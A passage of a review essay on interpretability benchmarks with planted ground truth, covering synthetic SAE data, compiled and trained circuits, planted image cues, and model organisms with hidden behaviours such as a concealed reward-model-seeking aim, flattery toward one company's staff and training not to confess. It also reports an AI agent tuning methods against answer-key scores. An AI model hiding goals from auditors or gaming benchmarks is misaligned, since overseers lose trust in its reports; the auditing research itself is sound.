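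An experiment in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* comes closer to a real prediction. An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly modified an SAE and tested it on the standard version of the benchmark. The F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.97, about the same as for the classifiers trained with labels. This shows that an SAE trained without labels can detect the planted features very well, although the agent chose its modifications using scores based on the answer key.

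If the benchmark resembled language models closely enough, the same modifications should also have improved SAEs on language models, but the author could not show a clear improvement. One modification, an encoder that refines its estimate over several steps, seemed to fail on language models at the setting that worked on the benchmark. The test was inconclusive because the measures available for real models are noisy, but the author suspects that the agent had adapted the SAE too closely to one artificial model.

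The case that SynthSAEBench is realistic is therefore modest. The benchmark reproduces some differences between SAE designs, but the evidence does not rule out other settings, and the paper acknowledges that the true settings are unknown. A method that does well on it is worth testing on a language model, but the result does not yet justify preferring the method there.

### Choosing settings fairly

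Taking settings from measurements can limit a builder's freedom, but statisticians often don't do this. Morris and colleagues found that 69 of 97 simulation studies that generated data from a statistical model based none of their settings on real data. The most careful study they found, on methods for combining clinical trials, took its settings from 14,886 published analyses.

But a single measurement is not enough. In *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data*, Sauer, Lange and colleagues (2025) call a generator realistic if it matches at least one real situation, and practically relevant if its settings are distributed as they are across all the situations to which the results should apply. Studies that use real data to choose settings almost always rely on one or two datasets, usually without a stated reason. Matching the length of activations in one layer of Pythia-160m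 makes that setting realistic for that layer. To make the setting practically relevant, a builder could measure several layers of each open model that meets stated criteria and use the full range of values.

Some settings are harder to measure because they describe the unknown features themselves. Estimating them from the latents of an existing SAE would be circular. If the SAE has absorption, for example, its latents for general features fire too rarely, and the planted features would too. A builder can instead label properties of real text, such as language, topic and part of speech, and count how often they occur and co-occur.

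The generator could reuse these real patterns and plant only the directions and strengths. Statisticians call this a semi-parametric simulation, because it resamples part of the data from a real dataset and generates the rest from a model. This method preserves complicated patterns of co-occurrence that nobody would think to specify, but Sauer and colleagues warn that it can also preserve accidental patterns in the dataset without anyone noticing. Also, people can label only the properties they think of, which may not be the ones a network represents.

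Where measurement cannot settle a value, the builder should vary it. Changing one setting at a time is cheap but cannot reveal whether two settings interact. Strong correlations might be harmless in 768 dimensions, for instance, but harmful in 256. Morris and colleagues therefore prefer to test all combinations. With two choices for each of five settings, there are 2⁵ = 32 generators:

- trees or no trees;
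- power-law or equal frequencies;
- weak or strong correlations;
- 256 or 768 dimensions;
- steady or variable strengths.

With trees, "equal" frequencies can only mean equal within each level, because four mutually exclusive children cannot each be as common as their parent.

Training five SAE designs on these generators, with five random seeds each, would require 800 runs. One run takes about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor, according to the post on autonomous research, so the full grid would take roughly 270 hours if all the designs trained equally fast. Running a well-chosen half of the combinations, known as a fractional factorial design, would halve that time and still show the main effect of each setting.

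Morris and colleagues also describe a check that takes less computation. The researcher changes settings one at a time, uses the results to predict performance at an untested combination, and then runs that combination. If the prediction fails, the settings interact and the researcher needs to explore further. None of the 100 simulation studies they reviewed used it.

The grid should include conditions that violate the assumptions of the method its builders favour. For a Matryoshka SAE, these could be data whose features don't form trees, or data in which the most common features belong to no tree. Another option is the generator in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which divides the features into equal groups, picks one group at random for each sample and activates several features from it. Features then occur together without any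 being the parent of another. To violate an assumption of SAEs in general, a builder could place some features on a circle. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features of this kind but note that scoring SAEs on them is difficult.

It also helps to withhold some generators while people develop their methods. A single public standard makes results comparable, but the experiment with the AI agent shows how quickly someone can optimize for it. After that experiment, the author planned a set of artificial models with different properties. Developers could tune their methods on some and report results on the others.

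Finally, the builder should publish the results for every generator, including any that they tried and dropped. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have released their code, trained SAEs and full results, which makes it much easier for others to extend the grid. An average over the grid can't replace the separate results, because it depends on which conditions the builder included. If a method wins only on data with trees, adding more conditions with trees will raise its average. Results for each setting let readers see where the method wins and judge whether their own data are likely to be similar.

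## Training networks that contain a known circuit

To test whether a method finds circuits, a benchmark builder needs a working network with a known circuit, not just synthetic activations. The builder can write the weights directly or train a network while forcing it to follow a given program.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles programs directly into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language for describing what transformers can compute. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in a text, and each layer adds its output to these lists. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP layers process each position separately. Tracr therefore uses MLP layers for RASP operations that act on single positions, and attention heads for operations that combine information from different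 positions.

One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". It has three steps:

1. Mark each position with 1 if its letter is "x" and 0 otherwise.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | x | a | c | x |
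| Mark (MLP layer) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction (attention head) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled network stores 14 numbers per position. Twelve describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. The circuit is one MLP layer and the attention head after it. Tracr's layers come in pairs, so the network also has an attention layer and an MLP layer that do nothing.

This answer key is exact, but the network is unlike a trained one because most of its weights are zero and it has no superposition. Every variable has its own dimensions, so the mark and the fraction can be read directly from the activations. A search method could succeed by relying on this separation, and settings tuned on such networks may not suit trained ones. Lindner and colleagues therefore call tests on compiled networks a minimum bar, but add that a method might also fail them because it relies on something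 that only real networks have.

"Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" trained a projection to compress its networks' activations into fewer dimensions, with the aim of making the networks more realistic. The program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens so far still worked with 6 numbers per position instead of 14. A compressed sorting program was also almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8. The original network used a separate dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed one seemed to store the target position as a single number. Training had changed how the network worked, so the original program was no longer an exact ground truth.

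### Training a network to follow a program

Interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes agreement with the program part of the training goal. The builder first assigns each variable in the program to a component of the network, such as an attention head. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Draw two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Pick a variable. Run the program on the base, but give that variable the value it has on the source.
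3. Run the network on the base, but give the assigned component the activation it has on the source.
4. Penalize any difference between the two outputs.

Suppose the program computes the fraction of opening brackets minus the fraction of closing brackets, one of the tasks in InterpBench. The base "(()" gives 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and the source "())" gives 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. If the program takes only the fraction of opening brackets from the source, it returns 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. The network must also return 0 after the matching swap, although neither input gives 0. A network that only gets the right answers on ordinary inputs could fail this test.

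This training never swaps components outside the circuit, so it cannot prevent them from helping to compute the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network of three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. The circuit component could output just x, and a second component could read that value and add 2x + 2, while the third does nothing.

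The correct output is 5 for a base of 1 and 14 for a source of 4. Swapping the circuit component also changes what the second component reads, so the network returns 4 + 10 = 14, which matches the program. The network passes every test in training, even though most of the computation happens in a component that the answer key leaves out. Swapping only the second component reveals the problem, because the network then returns 1 + 10 = 11 instead of 5.

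The strict version of the training adds a penalty for such changes. In simplified notation, the two losses are

L_swap = Loss(program(base, V from source), network(base, C from source))

L_strict = Loss(correct output for base, network(base, U from source)),

where C is the component assigned to variable V, and U is any component outside the circuit. A third loss checks ordinary accuracy without swaps. In the example, L_strict would penalize the difference between 11 and 5 until the second component stopped affecting the answer. Components outside the circuit may still add a constant to the output, since swapping a constant changes nothing.

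### Was the circuit really planted?

Gupta and colleagues trained 85 of InterpBench's 86 networks to follow Tracr programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 came from an existing collection. The last network follows a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' name-completion circuit. The main evaluation used 16 of the Tracr tasks, and the researchers added the other 69 later. They gave the networks up to four attention heads per layer so that some heads could lie outside the circuit, and trained the 16 main networks until each one passed every swap test on validation data.

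The researchers then replaced activations outside the circuit in several ways. If the circuit is complete, this should not change the output.

| What they replaced | Replacement | Result in the 16 main networks |
|---|---|---|
| One component outside the circuit | Its activation on another input | Output changed on at most 1% of inputs in 14 tasks, and at most 9% in the others |
| One component outside the circuit | Its average activation | Almost the same |
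| One component outside the circuit | Zero | Output changed on up to 43% of inputs in one task and 100% in another |
| All components outside the circuit | Their average activations | Output correct on 63–100% of inputs in 14 classification tasks, but 0% and 53% in two numerical tasks |
| All components outside the circuit | Zero | Output correct on 53–100% of inputs in the classification tasks, but 13% and 25% in the numerical tasks |

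The first row shows that strict training achieved its goal. Networks trained without the strictness loss did worse on this check, and some of their components outside the circuit had large effects. But the check uses the same kind of intervention as the training. The results were much worse when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or replaced everything at once. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but point out that such drastic replacements can disrupt any network by producing activations it never normally has.

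The 0% result is for the "x" program, where an answer counts as wrong if it is off by 0.05 or more. Accuracy rises to 84% with a tolerance of 0.25, but 0.25 is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1.

The later networks may be better in this respect. Training with their strictness loss swaps a random half of the components outside the planted circuit at once, which makes it harder for one component to take over when another is swapped. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang et al., 2026) tested ten of these networks by replacing all activations outside the circuit with activations from other inputs. The circuits gave the same answers as the full networks on 97–100% of new inputs. However, the test again used the same type of replacement as training, and the researchers had chosen networks whose circuits they could convert accurately from components to connections.

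An answer key can also list too many components. In the InterpBench network that copies its input, swapping one of the circuit's components had no measurable effect. A method that leaves this component out loses points, even though leaving it out seems reasonable.

### How realistic are the networks?

Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with Tracr networks and with "natural" ones, which they trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. For the "x" program, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each network's weight distribution and that of the natural network, which would be 0 if the two were identical. The divergence was 6.87 for the Tracr network and 0.16 for the strictly trained one. The strictly trained network therefore avoids the most obvious flaw of compiled networks, an unrealistic weight distribution, but networks with similar weight distributions can still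 compute in different ways.

A second check used ACDC, a method that searches for circuits by removing connections whose replacement barely affects the output. The researchers ran it at different thresholds, disabled the connections it rejected and recorded the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation between results for natural and strictly trained networks was 0.80, compared with 0.57 between natural and Tracr networks. Networks trained without the strictness loss did slightly better, at 0.86, so strictness may make networks slightly less realistic. The check also relies on one of the methods that the benchmark is meant to evaluate.

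The networks are still very small, and each performs only one task. They also have unusually small gradients. A gradient measures how much a tiny change in an activation would change the output. Several search methods depend on gradients.

### The ranking of 2024

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on the 16 main networks:

- ACDC replaces the signal on one connection after another, working backwards from the output.
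- Node-level subnetwork probing learns which components it can switch off without harming performance.
- Edge-level subnetwork probing does the same for connections.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection, without actually replacing it.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several points between two inputs.

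The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a method ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares each method with ACDC. The effect size is the probability that ACDC scores higher when one network is drawn at random for each method, with ties counting as half.

| Compared with ACDC | Effect size | p-value |
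|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 0.541 | 0.028 |
| Node-level subnetwork probing | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 |

ACDC, EAP-IG and edge-level probing were therefore close, node-level probing was worse and EAP was clearly last. The paper calls ACDC significantly better than edge-level probing, but the effect size of 0.541 is below the paper's own threshold for a small effect. The paper also says its p-values come from a test that treats the two sets of scores as unrelated. With 16 networks, that test would give a p-value of about 0.7 for this effect size, so the reported values probably come from a paired test, which compares the methods network by network.

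InterpBench and the paper that introduced ACDC share a co-author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, so the benchmark was not neutral towards ACDC. Gupta and colleagues suggest that their training produced the tiny gradients and that these may explain why EAP and subnetwork probing did poorly. They call InterpBench a worst-case test, which resembles the lower-bound claim for SynthSAEBench. But if a side effect of planting the circuit caused a method to fail, that failure is weak evidence about how the method would do on large language models.

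### Newer benchmarks and methods

In *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested more methods on a new network with a planted circuit and on four ordinary language models. They used InterpBench's procedure to train the planted network for the name-completion task. For the language models, whose true circuits are unknown, they measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains in circuits of different sizes. This score is the average distance from full preservation, so 0 is best. The table shows both scores for the name-completion task.

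| Method | Planted network (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small (distance, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, intermediate points between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, replacing with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, replacing with learned values | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (learns which connections to keep) | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP, replacing with values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
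| EAP-IG, intermediate points between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Attribution patching of single neurons, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching of single neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Exact patching of every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The two rankings are almost uncorrelated, with a rank correlation of about −0.03 when the random scores are left out. Exact patching, which makes each replacement whose effect EAP only estimates, came first on GPT-2 and last on the planted network. Without it, the correlation rises to about 0.35. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching scored poorly on the planted network because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time. But its AUROC of 0.28 is well below chance, and reversing its ranking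 of the connections would have given 0.72. This looks more like a problem with the signs of the scores or the answer key than a lack of data.

The disagreement does not show which ranking is right. The two columns use different measures as well as different networks, and with only one planted network nobody can tell how much the scores would vary. Inventors of both versions of EAP-IG also co-wrote MIB.

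*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight newer methods that three teams entered in a competition built on MIB. One successful entry discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, and another averaged the scores of several methods. The published results cover only the ordinary language models, so they show that the circuits reproduce behaviour well but not whether the methods recover a known circuit. Makou and colleagues mention earlier work that found the overlap between two circuits to be a poor guide to how faithfully they reproduce behaviour, so overlap and faithfulness scores cannot replace each other.

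*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also used InterpBench, to test a new method without interventions. The method, CircuitLasso, records activations and uses sparse regression to find which components predict which later ones. On the 16 main networks and the name-completion network, it averaged 3.16 errors per circuit, counting both missed and wrongly added connections, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. CircuitLasso took a third as long as EAP-IG. This comparison comes from the method's inventors and does not include ACDC.

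### Does the planting help the search?

The strictness loss trains a network so that swapping activations outside the circuit has no effect. ACDC then looks for the circuit by replacing activations and discarding the parts of the network where this has no effect. The training therefore builds in the property that ACDC relies on, much as a statistician might test a new method on data drawn from the model it assumes.

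In natural networks, effect sizes separate circuit components from the rest much less clearly. When Gupta and colleagues swapped attention heads in GPT-2 small, the average effect was 0.028 for heads in the published name-completion circuit and 0.009 for the others. Some heads outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. In InterpBench's name-completion network, the effects were 0.48 to 1 inside the circuit and at most 0.001 outside. Part of this difference arises because the planted circuit uses a whole layer for each variable, while GPT-2 spreads the computation over many heads.

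It is less clear that strict training helps intervention methods more than others. CircuitLasso nearly matched EAP-IG without any interventions. MIB's intervention-free method, information flow routes, matched one version of EAP-IG on the planted network but did far worse than EAP-IG on GPT-2. These results are evidence against a special advantage for interventions. But strict training could make the search easier for every method, because regression also finds little in components that add only a constant to the output.

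Geng and colleagues found evidence that planted networks are easier in another way. They took pairs of circuits of the same size found by ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG or edge-level probing, and checked how often a standard score ranked the circuit that reproduced the network's answers less well as the better one. The score compares the full network's output probabilities with those of the circuit when everything outside the circuit is replaced.

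| Replacement | Wrong preferences, four tasks in ordinary language models | Wrong preferences, ten InterpBench networks |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from other inputs | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average activations | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 28.9% |

Intervention-based scores were thus more reliable on the planted networks, as one would expect if the planting suited them. But the tasks and network sizes also differed, and ties lower the percentages. On seven of the ten InterpBench networks, the circuits found by EAP-IG reproduced the answers perfectly on average, so there was no worse circuit that could score higher. In one network, these circuits did better than the planted circuit (100% against 97.8%), so a planted circuit is not necessarily the only good answer.

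A direct test would plant the same programs in different ways and see whether the ranking changes. For each of the 16 main programs, a builder could train one network with swaps and another with average activations as replacements. A third could be trained without interventions. The builder would cut every connection outside the chosen circuit, train the network normally, and add components that perform an unrelated task so that the circuit does not stand out. The builder would need to check separately that the circuit in each network is complete.

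The benchmark should test some methods that intervene and some that don't. Suppose ACDC's AUROC is 0.10 higher than CircuitLasso's on networks whose circuits were planted with swaps, but only 0.02 higher on networks whose circuits were planted without interventions. The 0.08 difference between these leads would suggest that planting with swaps favours ACDC. Neither InterpBench nor MIB includes this comparison. InterpBench's networks usually took one to eight hours each to train on a single graphics processor, so 32 more would take roughly 32 to 256 hours.

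An easier test, which the existing code allows, is to vary the weight of the strictness loss. If ACDC's lead grows with the weight, the training is probably helping it. But a low weight lets components outside the circuit contribute to the output, so the builder must measure their effects at each weight and drop networks whose answer key is no longer correct.

Builders could also continue training a finished network on its task without any swaps. If the circuit survives, they can test the methods again on a network that may have lost the artificial side effects of planting, such as the tiny gradients. If the computation spreads to other components, they no longer know the true circuit, but they learn that the clean separation depended on the swaps.

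## Planting a signal in the training data

Benchmark builders can get a more ordinary network than those in InterpBench by training one in the usual way and altering only the training data. They add a cue that predicts the correct label, or examples of an unusual behaviour, and then test whether a method reveals what the network learned. This works even for large language models, but it gives the builder less control than interchange intervention training, which pushes a computation into chosen components. Altering the data doesn't determine how the network computes the answer, or even whether it uses the cue.

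### Planted cues in images

Researchers first used this design to test attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input mattered to a network's output. For an image classifier, the scores form a map of the important pixels.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They used 10 kinds of object and 10 kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each pairing, for a total of 100,000. They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene, then removed parts of the images to check what each classifier relied on. With 10 classes to choose from, guessing gives an accuracy of about 10%.

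| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object removed | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Scene removed | 93.1% | 9.8% |

The object therefore matters far more to the object classifier, and a good attribution method should give its pixels higher scores there. TCAV and GradCAM showed the largest contrast between the two classifiers. Guided backpropagation tended to highlight the object's edges even when the object mattered little. In another test, Yang and Kim added a dog-like patch adjusted so that it barely changed the classifier's output. Most methods still gave the patch much higher scores than the original pixels in over 80% of images.

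TCAV measures how strongly a concept, which the user defines with example images, affects a model's output. Kim was the lead author of the 2018 paper that introduced TCAV, so the comparison was not neutral, although GradCAM performed almost as well.

The correct attribution is less clear when both the cue and the rest of the image predict the label. In one of Yang and Kim's experiments, a dog appeared in every picture of a bamboo forest and in no other scene. Removing the dog reduced accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. The classifier used the dog but was usually right without it, so nobody can say exactly how much of the attribution should go to the dog.

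Zhou, Booth and colleagues solved this problem in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). They replaced the labels on photographs of two bird species with random ones, then added a cue, such as a watermark or a blur, to every image with a positive label. Only the cue predicts the label, so a classifier with 95% accuracy must be using it.

More generally, suppose the researcher keeps each label with probability r and flips it otherwise. A classifier that ignores the cue then has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.8, such a classifier could reach 80%, so an accuracy of 95% would show only that the cue contributes to the classifier's accuracy.

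A missing cue is also informative. If only positive images have a watermark in the corner, the classifier can recognize a negative image by its empty corner. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted attribution to that corner as correct in both kinds of image, and noted that earlier tests might have penalized it.

They trained 100 classifiers, 70 of which reached an accuracy above 95%, and tested five attribution methods on these. Nearly all the attribution should have fallen on the region that the cue could change. The best method, SHAP, put 69% there on average, but the region covered 40% of the image, so a random map would have scored about 40%.

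A similar test on beer reviews planted the label in the articles, with "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the network's total attention weight, which some researchers read as a measure of importance. Models that select a few words and classify the review from those alone did pass the test in most runs, picking out the articles almost perfectly.

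### Cues that the user does not suspect

In practice, people use attribution methods to find cues they do not know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs. They compared classifiers that relied on the cue with classifiers that did not.

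For hand X-rays with the tag, the maps from classifiers that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.65–0.81 to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Two unrelated images typically have a similarity well below 0.1. However, the maps from normal classifiers also reached 0.46–0.61, so a user could wrongly conclude that a normal classifier relied on the tag. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur.

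Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit to deploy. Participants who had not heard about possible cues did not conclusively reject the faulty classifiers with any of the three explanation methods. Those who had heard about them conclusively rejected the faulty classifiers only with TCAV, which can test only for concepts that the user thinks to specify. Kim co-wrote this study too. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a 2022 paper on the same problem, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

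In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) placed T- and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds and compared 16 attribution methods with four procedures that ignore the network, as a negative control. On smooth backgrounds, a filter that only detects edges beat nearly all the methods in two of the four tasks. A high score on such images is therefore poor evidence that a method reveals anything about the network.

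XAI-TRIS also shows that ground truth based on the data can be wrong for the network. Suppose one pixel contains a signal plus noise, s + n, and another contains only the same noise, n. A network can recover s by subtracting the second pixel from the first. The second pixel has no association with the label on its own, so Clark and colleagues count any attribution to it as an error. But that network's output depends on the second pixel, so a method that correctly described the network would get a lower score.

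Clark and colleagues want methods to identify features related to the label, and their answer key suits that aim. They also acknowledge that a network may use only some of the planted pixels, so one of their measures does not penalize a method for leaving some out. *AttributionLab*, a 2023 benchmark, uses fully synthetic settings for more control, but acknowledges that they may look primitive beside real images and networks.

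### Hidden behaviours in language models

Researchers now use the same design to test tools for auditing language models. They train a finished model further on a smaller, specialized dataset (fine-tuning) until it shows a chosen behaviour, and call the result a model organism. An auditor who does not know the behaviour then tries to find it.

In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, a language model had a hidden aim of getting high scores from the reward model, a program that grades the language model's answers during training. *AuditBench* reports that three of the four teams of human auditors discovered this aim. Their tools included sparse autoencoders. But the study tested only one model with one hidden aim, and auditors who have learned the answer cannot repeat the test.

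AuditBench replaces the human auditors with an AI agent. Its 56 models cover each hidden behaviour under every combination of two methods of planting it and two methods of training the model not to disclose it. Half the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 synthetic documents describing it.

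The agent could chat with each model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many automatically written passages for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many automatically written prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
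| Many automatically written openings that the model's answers must begin with | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

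Individual tools could still make a large difference. One model had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

The way the researchers planted a behaviour also affected which tools could find it. Plain-text continuation succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents, which are themselves plain text, but helped much less with the others. Another model had been trained to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company. When the agent made this model write user messages, the users in them claimed to work at Anthropic, as they did in its training data. This is a legitimate way to find a planted behaviour, but a behaviour that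 arose by accident during broad training may leave no such clue.

The answer key is also incomplete. The original model may have had problems of its own, and an agent that reports one of them gets no credit.

### Checking that the network learned the behaviour

Researchers who plant a signal in the training data know what the data contains, but not what the network computes. They therefore need to check that the network learned the cue or behaviour before they blame a method for missing it.

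For image classifiers, Adebayo and colleagues added the cue to images that the classifier had not assigned to the cue's class, and measured how often its prediction switched to that class. They counted a classifier as relying on the cue if its prediction switched on more than 85% of images, and as normal if it switched on fewer than 10% for every cue and class.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend a similar check for language models. It uses two rates:

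r = share of prompts with the trigger on which the model shows the behaviour

r₀ = share of otherwise identical prompts without the trigger on which it does so.

Researchers planted three biases in a model that answers medical questions, including a preference for aggressive treatment of young patients. Suppose such a model chooses aggressive treatment for 72% of young patients. If it also does so for 70% of older patients with the same symptoms, it has learned to prefer aggressive treatment in general, and an auditor who reports an age bias would be wrong. If it does so for only 10% of those older patients, it has learned the age bias.

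Some behaviours, such as flattering every user, have no clear trigger to remove. In these cases, researchers can compare the trained model with the original model. All 56 AuditBench models showed their trained behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

The training may also change other behavior, which is worth checking. Wang, Bau and Wallace retested 80 models from an earlier benchmark, which had learned to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. When asked to explain a decision, one of these models gave no reason. On a scale where the original model scores 100%, the 80 models averaged 86% for chat quality and 47% for how natural their written reasoning looked. Such damage puts auditors who question the model at a disadvantage to those who read its activations.

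Even after these checks, this kind of benchmark can fairly test only whether a method identifies the cue or the behaviour, not whether it finds the direction or circuit responsible.

Models that show a behaviour equally strongly can still differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give each of 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as recommending Italian dishes when the subject is food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases within six percentage points of a reference model. The success of four interpretability tools still varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one quirk to another. A tool's result on models trained with only one method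 may therefore depend more on that method than on the tool.

### Traces that fine-tuning leaves behind

One reason for this variation is that fine-tuning on a single subject can affect a model's activations even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned models, including 20 that had learned false facts from synthetic documents. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and calculated the average difference in activations at each of the first five positions:

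δⱼ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before), at position j.

They then translated δⱼ into words. Depending on the model and type of training, 20–80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning subject. They also added a multiple of δⱼ to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model that had learned false facts about baking produced something like the title of a baking manual.

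An AI agent with these results and five chances to question the models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 chances. An agent that had the results but asked no questions identified the subject for 82%.

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the trace. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict the documents better by always representing baking, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along δⱼ with the original model's. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents became worse in all three models tested. Predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them, as expected if the trace had been making those predictions worse. The third model had changed so much that its result on ordinary text was unclear. The kind of broad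 fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace.

These traces favour tools that compare a model before and after training. Suppose the average activation is (10, 4) before fine-tuning and (10, 5) after. Subtraction gives (0, 1), which isolates the change. A tool given only (10, 5) must identify which part is unusual. Szablewski and colleagues also found that tools generally did better when they had the original model for comparison, but pointed out that many real models have no natural counterpart to compare against.

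Using a more distant comparison model does not remove the advantage. Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with versions from before chat training, so the difference included everything the models learned in that training, but their agent still identified the planted subject about as well. A benchmark should therefore report results with and without a comparison model separately, and rank tools for the situation its users will face.

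### Making the planted models more realistic

The simplest remedy is to mix ordinary data into the fine-tuning set, so the documents no longer all share a subject. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary texts. Adding only 4,000 weakened the traces substantially. With 40,000, their agent's average grade no longer exceeded the grade given for identifying the general subject.

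But mixing also made some models, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B, learn the false facts less well, so part of the improvement may have come from this weaker learning. Szablewski and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the strength of the behaviour roughly constant. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding an equal amount of ordinary data made the quirk much harder to find in two, made it much easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

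Mixing in ordinary data can also introduce new oddities. In the medical models of Wang, Bau and Wallace, adding chat data made the written reasoning less like the original model's in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the answers used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. These models had almost no readable traces without the chat data, so mixing was unnecessary. It makes sense to measure the traces first and add ordinary data only if they are a problem.

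Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend two other changes. The first is to train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of on examples to imitate, which preserved more of the original model's medical knowledge. The second is to move the finished model part of the way back towards the original by averaging their weights:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_finetuned.

In a model with the age bias, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before, but at 0.6 or less it was too weak to meet their standard. As q fell over the range they tested, the model's medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's.

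A model that stays closer to the original may be easier or harder to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of the Lottery models and found that a simple tool for reading activations generally revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. In their own gender-biased models, a related tool revealed less when chat quality was better. These correlations do not show which way the damage from fine-tuning biases a benchmark.

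Szablewski and colleagues tried to make the planting more natural. They repeated one stage of a model's original training with the quirk worked into the data, which often made the quirk harder to find. This takes a lot of compute and requires access to the original training data. Distillation, in which a fresh model learns the quirk from the answers of a fine-tuned teacher model, takes less compute. Activation oracles averaged 41.1% accuracy on the directly trained models and 16.3% on the distilled ones. Their accuracy was 5.6% on models distilled from teachers trained on preference pairs.

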